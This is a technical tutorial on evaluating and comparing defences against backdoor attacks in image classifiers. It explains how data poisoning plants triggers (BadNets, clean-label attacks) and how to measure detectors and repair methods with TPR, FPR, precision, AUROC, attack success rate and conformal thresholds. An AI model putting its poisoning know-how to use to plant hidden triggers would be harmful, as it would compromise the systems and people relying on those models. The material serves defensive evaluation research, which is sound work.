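# How to evaluate and fairly compare backdoor defences

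## Backdoor attacks, defences against them and the four basic measures

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern or condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering someone else's training data, interfering with the training itself, or editing the parameters of a trained model. Altering the data, known as data poisoning, is the most studied method, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

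Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first such attack in *BadNets*. They trained a street-sign detector on images in which some stop signs had a small sticker and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The model classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within about three percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary images would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

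### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Suppose an image classifier is to be trained on 50,000 images, 5,000 in each of 10 classes, as in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles that researchers very often use to test backdoor defences. An attacker wants the model to classify every image with a small chequered square in one corner as "bird", the target class. The attacker picks 500 images from the other nine classes, pastes the square onto each, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back. The victim then trains the model in the usual way, which adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. Because the square always comes with the label "bird", and nothing about a frog helps to predict that label, the model learns to associate the square with "bird". The attacker can then paste the square onto any picture and get "bird".

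The 500 altered images are the poisoned samples, and the poison rate is 500/50,000, or 1%. Some papers instead report the poisoned share of a single class, which here is 9.1% because the "bird" class now holds 5,500 images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), for example, describes an attack on 6% of a class that affects only 0.6% of the training set. Some attackers, including Gu and colleagues, add poisoned copies and keep the originals, which makes the training set slightly larger. An attack can work with far fewer than 500 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 (0.15%) when they repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

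An attack that changes labels, like this one, is called a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that a mislabelled image, such as a frog labelled as a bird, looks wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the worst fit.

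In a clean-label attack every label stays correct, because the attacker puts the trigger only on images that show birds. Adding the trigger alone works poorly, since the model can recognise the bird without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even with the trigger on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the attack worked more than half the time for only one class in ten. They then made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, for instance with small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier. This raised the success rate above 50% for half of the classes with only 75 poisoned images. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but considers them more realistic, since many attackers can submit data without controlling its labels. For example, someone who uploads a file to a malware-sharing service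 does not decide how antivirus engines will label it.

A defence can do well against dirty-label attacks and badly against clean-label ones. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) begins by training without labels to break the link between the trigger and the false label. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. DBD identified 99% of the poisoned samples in a simple dirty-label attack but 30% in a clean-label attack, where there were no false labels.

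### The jobs a defence may do

What a defence returns is a better guide to what to measure than the stage at which it acts. Papers usually sort defences by stage, according to whether they act before, during or after training, or at run time, but some defences fit more than one stage. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with code for 32 defences, places Activation Clustering before training in its literature review and after training in its table of defences. Both make sense, because the method inspects the training set but needs a model trained on that set.

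| Job | Output | Measures that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-sample detection | A flag on each suspect training example | TPR and FPR over training examples; clean accuracy and ASR once someone retrains on what is left |
| Run-time input detection | A flag on each input to a deployed model | TPR and FPR over triggered and clean inputs |
| Backdoored-model detection | One verdict per model | TPR and FPR over a collection of models |
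| Backdoor removal (repair) | An altered model | Clean accuracy and ASR, before and after |
| Robust training | A model trained on the suspect data | Clean accuracy and ASR; TPR and FPR only if the method singles out examples along the way |

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and ASR is the attack success rate; their formulas come below.

Most methods for detecting poisoned samples follow what Qi, Xie and colleagues call a post-hoc workflow (*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, 2022). The defender lets the attack succeed by training a model on the suspect data, then looks for something in that model that separates poisons from clean samples. Activation Clustering, for example, searches each class for a group of training images whose internal representations in the model stand apart from the rest. The defender then deletes the flagged images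 and can train any kind of model on those that remain.

Run-time detection checks inputs as they arrive. STRIP, a detector from 2019, perturbs an input in many ways and records how much the predictions vary. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) explains that a triggered input gives nearly the same prediction every time, because the trigger outweighs the other changes to the image. Other run-time methods try to recover the right prediction instead of flagging the input. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) puts Orion, ZIP and SampDetox in this group. These methods output a class label, so clean accuracy and ASR suit them better than a detection rate.

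A detector of backdoored models gives one yes-or-no verdict per model, so computing its detection rate requires many models, some backdoored and some not. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes the TrojAI leaderboard, which provides such a pool. A TPR of 90% here means that the detector caught 90% of the backdoored models. This is a different measure from the share of poisoned images caught in a dataset, though an abstract may report both as a TPR of 90%.

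Removal defences change a trained model, commonly by pruning (deleting neurons the defender suspects of serving the backdoor) or fine-tuning (training the model briefly further, often on clean data). They have no TPR to report because they don't flag anything.

Only some robust-training methods can also be scored as detectors. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on the observation that models often learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. In the version that Guo and colleagues ran, it trains for 10 passes over the data, sets aside the 5% of examples that the model already fits best, retrains on the other 95%, and finally trains the model to unlearn the set-aside examples. Setting examples aside amounts to detection, so this step can be scored. In the running example, ABL would set aside 2,500 images, of which at most 500 could be poisoned, so at least 2,000 would be clean however well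 the method worked. Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense, another robust-training method in the same comparison, never separates poisoned from clean examples, so Guo and colleagues had to leave it out of their detection results.

### The four measures

For a detector, "positive" normally means poisoned and "negative" means clean, as in *TED-LaST* (2025), a paper on a detector of triggered inputs. A method that searches for clean data may reverse these terms, so it is worth checking how a paper uses them. For example, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) seeks a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, and its "precision" is the share of selected images that are clean.

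Under the usual convention each item falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are poisoned items that the detector flags and false negatives (FN) are poisoned items that it misses; false positives (FP) are clean items that it flags and true negatives (TN) are clean items that it leaves alone. Then

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

The denominator of the TPR is the total number of poisoned items, and that of the FPR is the total number of clean items. Neither denominator depends on how many items the detector flags.

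The other two measures describe a model. Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to input $x$, $y$ for the true class, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. Over a set of test images that played no part in training,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of clean test images with } F(x) = y}{\text{number of clean test images}},$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t \text{ and } F(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t}.$$

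Suppose now that a poisoned-sample detector goes through the 50,000 training images of the running example with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 990 | 48,510 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,440 | 48,560 | 50,000 |

The TPR is 450/500, or 90%, and the FPR is 990/49,500, or 2%. Despite the low FPR, fewer than a third of the flagged images are poisoned, because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. The defender deletes all 1,440 flagged images and trains a new model on the remaining 48,560. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, and the new model classifies 9,300 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. This is believable, since Wu and colleagues reached 93.65% with a standard network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. To find the ASR, the evaluator pastes the square onto the 9,000 test images that do not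 show birds. If the model classifies 6,300 of them as birds, the ASR is 70%.

So a detector that caught 90% of the poisons may leave behind an attack that works 70% of the time. The 70% is hypothetical but plausible, because the 50 missed poisons are 0.1% of the remaining data, not far below the 0.15% that sufficed for Turner and colleagues. A good TPR shows that the detector finds most poisons, but checking whether the backdoor survives requires retraining the model and testing it.

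The TPR means little without the FPR. A defender who deletes a random half of the training set gets a TPR of about 50%, and Zeng and colleagues use this as their baseline for poison detection. DBD's TPR of 99% against the dirty-label attack is less impressive given its FPR of 47%. Against the clean-label attack, it flagged 30% of the poisons and 51% of the clean images, which is worse than chance. However, DBD is meant to produce a sound model rather than identify poisons, and it still uses the suspect images without their labels.

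The condition $y \neq t$ in the ASR also matters. If the target class is "bird", a bird with a square on it that the model classifies as "bird" is a correct answer, not a success for the attacker. Turner et al. and Qi et al. both exclude such images, but the formula in Abbasi et al. averages over the whole test set. With ten equal classes, a model that has no backdoor and recognises 93% of birds, with or without the square, would score at least 9.3% by that formula. Ordinary errors will also put some triggered images from other classes in the target class, so *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports the ASR of a corresponding clean model on the same triggered images alongside that of the backdoored model.

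In practice, a defender can measure only clean accuracy. The other three measures require knowing which items are poisoned or what the trigger looks like, so evaluators plant the backdoors themselves.

### The clean base set

Many defences also receive a small set of examples that the defender trusts to be clean. Zeng and colleagues call it the base set, and other papers call it the reserved, auxiliary or reference set. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes access to such data as a standard assumption, and more than twenty of the 32 defences in BackdoorBench take a clean subset as input. The size of the set varies widely. Qi and colleagues allow their detector between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, which a defender might photograph and label in person or obtain from a trustworthy source. Guo and colleagues assume 10 per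 class. The detector in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) needs at least one per class, and *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assumes that the defender has none. Any two of these could produce the confusion table above, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. But a detector with 2,000 trusted images can use them to learn what an ordinary bird looks like and to set its cut-off so that it flags only 2% of images known to be clean, while a detector with no trusted images has to learn what a bird looks like and choose its cut-off using data that may be poisoned. We cannot tell from the equal scores how the second detector would have done with the same 2,000 images, and the scores do not help a defender who has no trusted images, because that defender cannot run the first detector.

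## Scoring a detector: true positives, false alarms and thresholds

The TPR and FPR do not settle how many of a detector's flags are correct, because that also depends on how rare the poisons are. Take a detector with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 1%, running on 50,000 training images:

| Poisons in the data | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 450 | 92% |
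| 500 | 490 | 495 | 50% |
| 50 | 49 | 500 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The detector is equally good at telling a poison from a clean image in every row. Only the number of poisons changes.

### Precision and the poison rate

The last column is the precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned. For a general formula, write $N$ for the number of items and $\pi$ for the poison rate. There are $\pi N$ poisons, of which the detector flags $\text{TPR} \times \pi N$, and $(1-\pi)N$ clean items, of which it flags $\text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)N$. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, $N$ cancels:

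$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The ratio of correct to false flags is even simpler:

$$\frac{TP}{FP} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor describes the detector and the second describes the dataset. When poisons are rare, halving the poison rate roughly halves the number of poisons caught per false alarm. By the same equation, a defender who wants 90% precision at a TPR of 98% needs an FPR of about 0.11% if 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 0.011% if 0.1% is.

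*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces this argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting intrusions in computer networks, where attacks are much rarer than ordinary activity. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had FPRs of around one in a hundred. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) recommends reporting precision and recall (another name for the TPR) when attacks are rare, but warns that precision misleads if attacks are more common in the test data than in practice.

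*TED-LaST* gives a precision of at least 94% against two attacks designed to evade detection, measured on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples. Against one of these attacks, Adap-Blend, on CIFAR-10, the precision was 94.0% and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) was 93.7%. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, these two figures imply a TPR of about 93% and an FPR of about 6%. If only one input in a hundred carried a trigger, a detector with the same TPR and FPR would have a precision of about 14%, and its F1 score would fall too.

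Overall accuracy is an even worse measure when poisons are rare. A detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate on the 50,000 images with 500 poisons. Arp and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with an Android malware detector. On a harder set of apps, its recall fell from 96% to 85%, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

The FPR also depends on which clean items it covers. Some detectors first look for a suspicious class and then search only that class. *SCR* (2026) describes one that caught at least 98% of poisons in every test, with a mean FPR below 2% on each of three datasets. When the data contained no poisons, it found no suspicious class and removed nothing. Suppose such a detector identifies the "bird" class in the running example and wrongly flags 1% of the class's 5,000 clean images, or 50 false alarms. If it also catches 490 poisons, its precision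 is 91%. The FPR is 1% within the class but 0.1% over the whole dataset, so a paper should state which one it reports.

Every detector is worth testing on clean data, because a defender seldom knows whether an attack has taken place. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a tool for medical images that raised no false alarms on clean chest X-rays with any of five random seeds. On clean CIFAR-10 data, however, it could flag about 3% of images, depending only on the training seed. That would be about 1,500 false alarms in a dataset of 50,000 images.

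### A different quantity under the name FPR

Some papers use "false positive rate" for the share of *flagged* items that are clean. The usual name for this is the false discovery rate, which equals one minus the precision. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) defines FPR this way and cites four earlier papers for the measure, so this usage is probably common in work on models of program code.

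The two quantities can differ greatly. The detector in the previous section's table has an FPR of 2%, but its FPR would be 69% by the definition of Le and colleagues, because 990 of its 1,440 flags were wrong. They also had the defence remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, even when only 1% was poisoned. If a detector flags 10% of a dataset with 1% poisons, at least 90% of its flags must be wrong, however good its scores are, though its true FPR could be as low as 9%.

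When a paper gives no formula, a reader can often work out which quantity it means. A detector cannot flag more clean items than it flags in total, so one that flags 3% of a mostly clean dataset cannot have a true FPR much above 3%.

### ROC curves and how to summarise them

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. If higher scores are more suspicious, lowering the threshold catches more poisons but also flags more clean items. One pair of TPR and FPR therefore describes a detector at only one threshold.

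The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean item. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Neither the curve nor its area depends on the poison rate, so the AUROC is convenient for comparing results across datasets, but a high value does not guarantee high precision.

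The AUROC also weights thresholds that nobody would use as heavily as those a defender might choose. Two hypothetical detectors, each examining 500 poisons and 49,500 clean images, show how much this can matter.

- Detector A gives 300 poisons higher scores than any clean image. The other 200 are spread evenly among the clean images, as if it had scored them at random.
- Detector B gives 990 clean images, perhaps ones with odd borders, higher scores than any poison. It ranks every poison above the remaining 48,510 clean images.

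For A, a random poison has a 60% chance of being among the 300 that outrank every clean image. Otherwise it has an even chance of outranking a random clean image, so the AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. For B, every poison outranks 98% of the clean images, so the AUROC is 0.98. At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows 49 false alarms, A catches its 300 easy poisons and B catches none.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
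|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 60% | 0% |
| TPR at 2% FPR | 61% | 100% |
| FPR at 100% TPR | almost 100% | 2% |

Whether A or B is better depends on what happens to the flagged images. A is better if someone inspects each one by hand, because at an FPR of 0.1% it flags 349 images, 300 of them poisoned. B is better if the flagged images are deleted before training, because at an FPR of 2% it removes every poisoned image, along with 990 clean ones. A leaves about 200 poisoned images in the training set, well above the 75 that were enough for Turner and colleagues to plant a backdoor.

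The case for reporting the TPR at a very low FPR comes largely from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* made this case by showing that a popular attack identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%.

The 2021 paper recommends plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which spread out the region of low FPRs, and optionally adding the TPR at one fixed low FPR. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives a real case like that of A and B, in which two attacks on CIFAR-10 both had an AUROC of about 0.81 but one found far more members at very low FPRs. As a compromise, *LeakBoost* (2026) uses the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, which is less sensitive to the choice of a single point.

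*ImpMIA* justifies the focus on low FPRs by noting that a missed member usually does little harm in a privacy attack. This reasoning applies only partly to backdoors, because a missed poisoned sample can keep a backdoor working. For a detector that cleans training data, the FPR at a TPR of 100% is therefore also informative, since it measures the fraction of clean samples wrongly flagged when every poisoned sample is caught.

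Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, report an average AUROC of 0.987 and an average FPR at 100% TPR of 5.79% for CASCADE, their detector of poisoned image-caption pairs. At their poison rate of 0.5%, that FPR means discarding 11 or 12 clean pairs for every poisoned one. A weakness of FPR at 100% TPR is that it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring poison. If a detector ranks 499 poisons perfectly and one near the bottom, its FPR at 100% TPR is close to 100%. Also reporting the FPR at 95% TPR shows whether a few low-scoring poisons are responsible.

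### Ways of fixing the threshold

An evaluator can read any point off a ROC curve, but a defender has to choose a threshold without knowing which items are poisoned. A threshold rule leaks the answer if it uses information that only the evaluator has.

The simplest choice of threshold is each method's recommended default. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with 12 others run this way. One test used the BadNets attack on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as large as most others. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in a model's internal representations, caught 55.6% of poisons with an FPR of 1.2%, while BBCaL caught 95.7% with an FPR of 18.4%. These results do not show which method assigns better scores, because BBCaL might catch more or fewer than 55.6% if its threshold were strict enough for an FPR of 1.2%. Default thresholds clearly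 show which method is better only when it does better on both measures, as TED (96.2% and 4.8%) did against MSPC (88.2% and 45.1%).

A default threshold can also leak information about the test if it was chosen using the same attacks as the comparison. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which detects triggered prompts for image generators, tried five thresholds and adopted the one with the best trade-off between precision and recall on the attacks it evaluated. Half of its test prompts carried triggers, so that threshold may flag too many clean prompts where triggers are rare.

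A second approach is for the defender to score clean examples and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of their scores, which should give an FPR of about 5%. *TED-LaST* does this with 200 clean samples per class. The defender must have clean examples, and they must be separate from the test items so that no test data leaks into the threshold. This rule is well suited to comparisons because using the same clean examples and percentile for every method gives them all roughly the same FPR, which makes their TPRs comparable.

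Other methods rely on the number of poisons. In Le and colleagues' version, Spectral Signatures takes an upper limit on that number and removes 1.5 times as many items from each class. With a limit of 500 and ten classes, it removes 7,500 images. Even with perfect scores that catch all 500 poisons, this removal rule makes the FPR at least 14%. If the attacker had poisoned 2,000 images, all labelled "bird", the method could remove at most 750 of them.

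Giving the method the true number of poisoned examples reveals part of the answer, so Le and colleagues call it impractical to assume that this number is known. They instead remove a fixed 15% of the data, but this figure still depends partly on the attacks, because they chose it to be about 1.5 times the highest poison rate in their tests. A fairer test gives the method a guess made in advance, then repeats the run with guesses several times too high and too low.

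The most serious leak comes from trying many thresholds or settings on the test data and reporting the best. Arp and colleagues list this among ten common pitfalls in security research and recommend tuning on separate validation data. For backdoors, the validation data should also contain different attacks from the test data, since a threshold tuned on one chequered-square trigger may suit another unusually well. Le and colleagues picked the best of 28 settings for each attack to show that the usual settings were often poor. This is a sound way to show what a method could achieve, but comparing those results with another method's results at default settings would be unfair.

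The AUROC, the TPR at a fixed FPR and the FPR at 100% TPR all use the test labels too. They compare methods fairly, because each method gets the same help, but they measure the quality of the scores, not the performance a defender would get. A comparison needs both these metrics and results at a threshold that a defender could have set.

### What a clean calibration set can guarantee

Conformal calibration can set a threshold from clean scores with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a defender has scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for $n$ clean images, and a new image has score $s$. If the new image is also clean, and all $n+1$ images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank, ignoring ties. It is the highest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and among the top $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$.

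The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } c_i \text{ with } c_i \ge s}{n+1}.$$

If the defender flags an image whenever $p \le \alpha$, the probability of flagging a clean one is at most $\alpha$. But $p$ is never smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so with any lower $\alpha$ the rule flags nothing. The lowest false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee while still being able to flag images is therefore $1/(n+1)$. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes 99 clean images, and 0.1% takes 999. With only ten clean images per class and a separate threshold for each class, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

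Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, examine adding randomness as a way round this limit. For example, a defender could flag an image that outscores all $n$ clean ones only if a coin lands heads. This halves the guaranteed level, but also the chance of catching such an image when it is poisoned. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

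The limit is more severe for a defender who wants to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, by keeping it below some level $\alpha$. The standard tool, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all $m$ items, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ items with the smallest p-values. Deng and Fu note that since no p-value is below $1/(n+1)$, the procedure must flag at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ items or none.

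For 50,000 images and a false discovery rate of 10%, this minimum is 500 flags if the defender has 1,000 clean images and 1,993 flags if the defender has 250. So with 250 clean images and 500 poisons, the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing, even if every poison outscores every clean image. With 50 poisons, the defender would need about 10,000 clean images to bring the minimum down to 50.

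*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the procedure controls the false discovery rate here, on average. This needed proof because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set and so are not independent (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so a defender with an unlucky set may have a higher FPR than $\alpha$. With 100 clean images and $\alpha$ = 5%, the average FPR is just under 5%, but about one calibration set in twenty gives an FPR above 9%.

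Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, offer a stronger guarantee for detectors of triggered inputs. Their rule keeps the FPR below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of clean examples, provided that

$$\alpha > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the default of 1,000 clean examples and 95% confidence, the smallest permitted $\alpha$ is 4.3%. An $\alpha$ of 1% would require more than 18,000 examples. The formula is cautious because it covers every threshold at once. A defender who decides in advance to flag only inputs that score higher than all 1,000 clean examples can be 95% confident of an FPR below 0.3%.

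All these results require exchangeability, which is easy to violate. The clean examples must come from the same source as the clean part of the suspect data. They must also not have been used to build the score, so Bates and colleagues train the detector on half of the clean data and calibrate it on the other half. A similar problem arises when the items are whole models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a threshold set at the highest clean score wrongly flagged two clean models trained with a lower learning rate.

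RPP, a detector by Lin and colleagues, can have an FPR far above its guaranteed bound. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the model's predicted probabilities barely change. With 100 clean images and $\alpha$ = 5%, the stated bound on the FPR is about 6%. On balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the measured FPR ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. Lin and colleagues averaged their results over several runs, so one unlucky calibration set probably doesn't explain the excess. A more plausible explanation is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so noise may change those predictions less and make clean training images look poisoned. Anyone who uses a conformal threshold should therefore measure the FPR as well.

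The guarantee does not cover the TPR. Xian and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the triggered inputs, which the defender has never seen. In CASCADE, Chen and colleagues try to limit missed poisons by reversing the test. They calibrate on pairs that the first stage flags as poisoned, and a new pair is labelled clean only if it differs enough from them. The guarantee then requires the flagged pairs to be exchangeable with the remaining poisons. This is doubtful, because the first stage selects the pairs with the most extreme scores, and subtler poisons may not resemble them.

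### Publishing the counts

The simplest way to fix most of these problems is to publish the four raw counts (TP, FN, FP and TN) for every run. A reader can then compute the precision at any poison rate, check what a paper means by FPR, and see how much data supports a percentage. An FPR of 0.1% on 1,000 clean images, for instance, is a single false alarm. Rounding can also hide false alarms, since an FPR printed as 0.0% could mean 24 of them among 49,500 clean images.

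*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports that, in five runs on X-ray data, its tool flagged 470, 468, 469, 471 and 466 of 471 poisons, with no false alarms. It also gives the class sizes, without which readers could not tell that poisons made up 28% of the class searched, a far easier setting than one poison in a hundred. Publishing each item's score and whether it was poisoned takes little more effort, and it lets others draw the whole ROC curve or apply their own threshold rule.

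## Measuring whether the attack still works after the defence

The attack success rate (ASR) of the finished model shows whether the attack still works, however well a detector scores. To compute it, the evaluator adds the trigger to test images from outside the target class and measures the fraction that the model assigns to that class, as Riaz and Yu (2026) do in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. The evaluator must use the same trigger for every defence and state its strength. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested the Blended attack, which mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image. They mixed in noise at a ratio of 0.1 during training and 0.2 at test time. Testing at 0.1 might well have given a lower ASR.

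### How target-class images inflate the ASR

In the running example, leaving the 1,000 test birds in adds 930 correct answers to the count of successful attacks. How much this matters depends on the true ASR:

| Attacks that succeed on the 9,000 other images | Correct ASR | ASR with birds included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.3% |
| 90 | 1% | 10.2% |
| 450 | 5% | 13.8% |
| 8,550 | 95% | 94.8% |

The mistake hardly changes the result for the undefended model in the last row, but it makes good defences look mediocre and similar to one another. A defence with an ASR of 1% lets through a fifth as many attacks as one with 5%, but the mistake inflates these figures to 10.2% and 13.8%. With 200 equal classes, the inflation would be at most half a percentage point.

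If a paper doesn't give its ASR formula, readers may be able to infer it from the results. On a ten-class task, an ASR well below 9% from a model with good clean accuracy means the evaluator excluded target-class images. If the best defences are all around 10%, the evaluator probably included them. In that case, a reader who knows the share $r$ of triggered target-class images that the model classifies correctly can recover the correct ASR for ten equal classes by subtracting $0.1r$ from the reported figure and dividing by 0.9.

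### The undefended model and the clean model

An ASR of 10% after a defence means little without the ASR before it. *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of cleaning a poisoned dataset. In its CIFAR-10 tests against a clean-label attack called LC, Activation Clustering flagged about 48% of the poisoned images and 49% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting images at random. Yet the model trained on the remaining images had an ASR of only 11.4%. Against the other seven attacks, where the method detected poisons just as badly, the ASR stayed above 91%. LC was probably weak from the start, but the comparison doesn't include the undefended ASR needed to confirm this. Min and colleagues dropped LC from their tests on two larger datasets because it did not reliably plant a backdoor there.

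The other reference point is the ASR of a clean model with the same architecture, which shows how low a good defence can bring the ASR of a backdoored one. For four attacks on CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues measured rates of 0.57% to 0.90% on a clean model. FST, a fine-tuning defence, reduced the backdoored models' rates to between 0.41% and 0.81%. Differences between defences in this range don't show which one removed more of the backdoor, because ordinary classification errors account for the entire ASR. The clean model's rate can be higher if the trigger covers part of the object or resembles something in the target class, so it has to be measured for each trigger.

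### Robust accuracy

The ASR counts only errors in which the model assigns a triggered input to the attacker's target class. Suppose the target class is a speed-limit sign. If a repaired model instead classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign, the ASR falls but the car still does not stop. Robust accuracy accounts for such errors because it measures the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their correct class.

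Wu and colleagues state that ASR and robust accuracy never add up to more than 100%. This holds only if the evaluator leaves out images from the target class. If the target class is "bird", a triggered bird classified as "bird" would count towards both, so a model that classifies every triggered image as "bird" would have an ASR of 100% and a robust accuracy of 10% on the full ten-class test set.

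When images from the target class are excluded, the ASR, the robust accuracy and the share of triggered images that the model puts in other wrong classes add up to 100%. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR to 5% and the robust accuracy is 70%. Of 9,000 triggered images, the model classifies 450 as birds, the target class, and 6,300 correctly. It puts the remaining 2,250, or 25%, in wrong classes that the attacker did not choose.

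In BackdoorBench, this shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). Wu and colleagues conclude that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more alternatives. Ordinary errors explain part of the shortfall, since one of their standard networks reached only 58% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even when trained on unpoisoned data. But they can't explain why the shortfall was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, because the same network was more accurate on GTSRB. Comparing robust accuracy with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images separates ordinary errors from damage that the defence failed to undo.

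A defence can also beat others on one measure but not the other. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compared three defences on GTSRB after an attacker had adjusted the triggers to get past them. SAU, which fine-tunes the model, was better than the paper's own method at keeping images out of the target class, but all three defences classified similar numbers of images correctly.

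### Composite scores

Some papers combine the ASR and clean accuracy into one number. BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Wu and colleagues took from an earlier paper, and adds a robust improvement rate (RIR) of its own. Write $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ for the falls in ASR and clean accuracy after the defence, and $G$ for the gain in robust accuracy, all as fractions. Then

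$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2},$$

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, G) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows them for invented results for a backdoored model with a clean accuracy of 93%, an ASR of 95% and a robust accuracy of 4%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
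|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 95% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 83% | 5% | 78% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B | 93% | 15% | 79% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| C | 93% | 5% | 40% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Always answers "frog" | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

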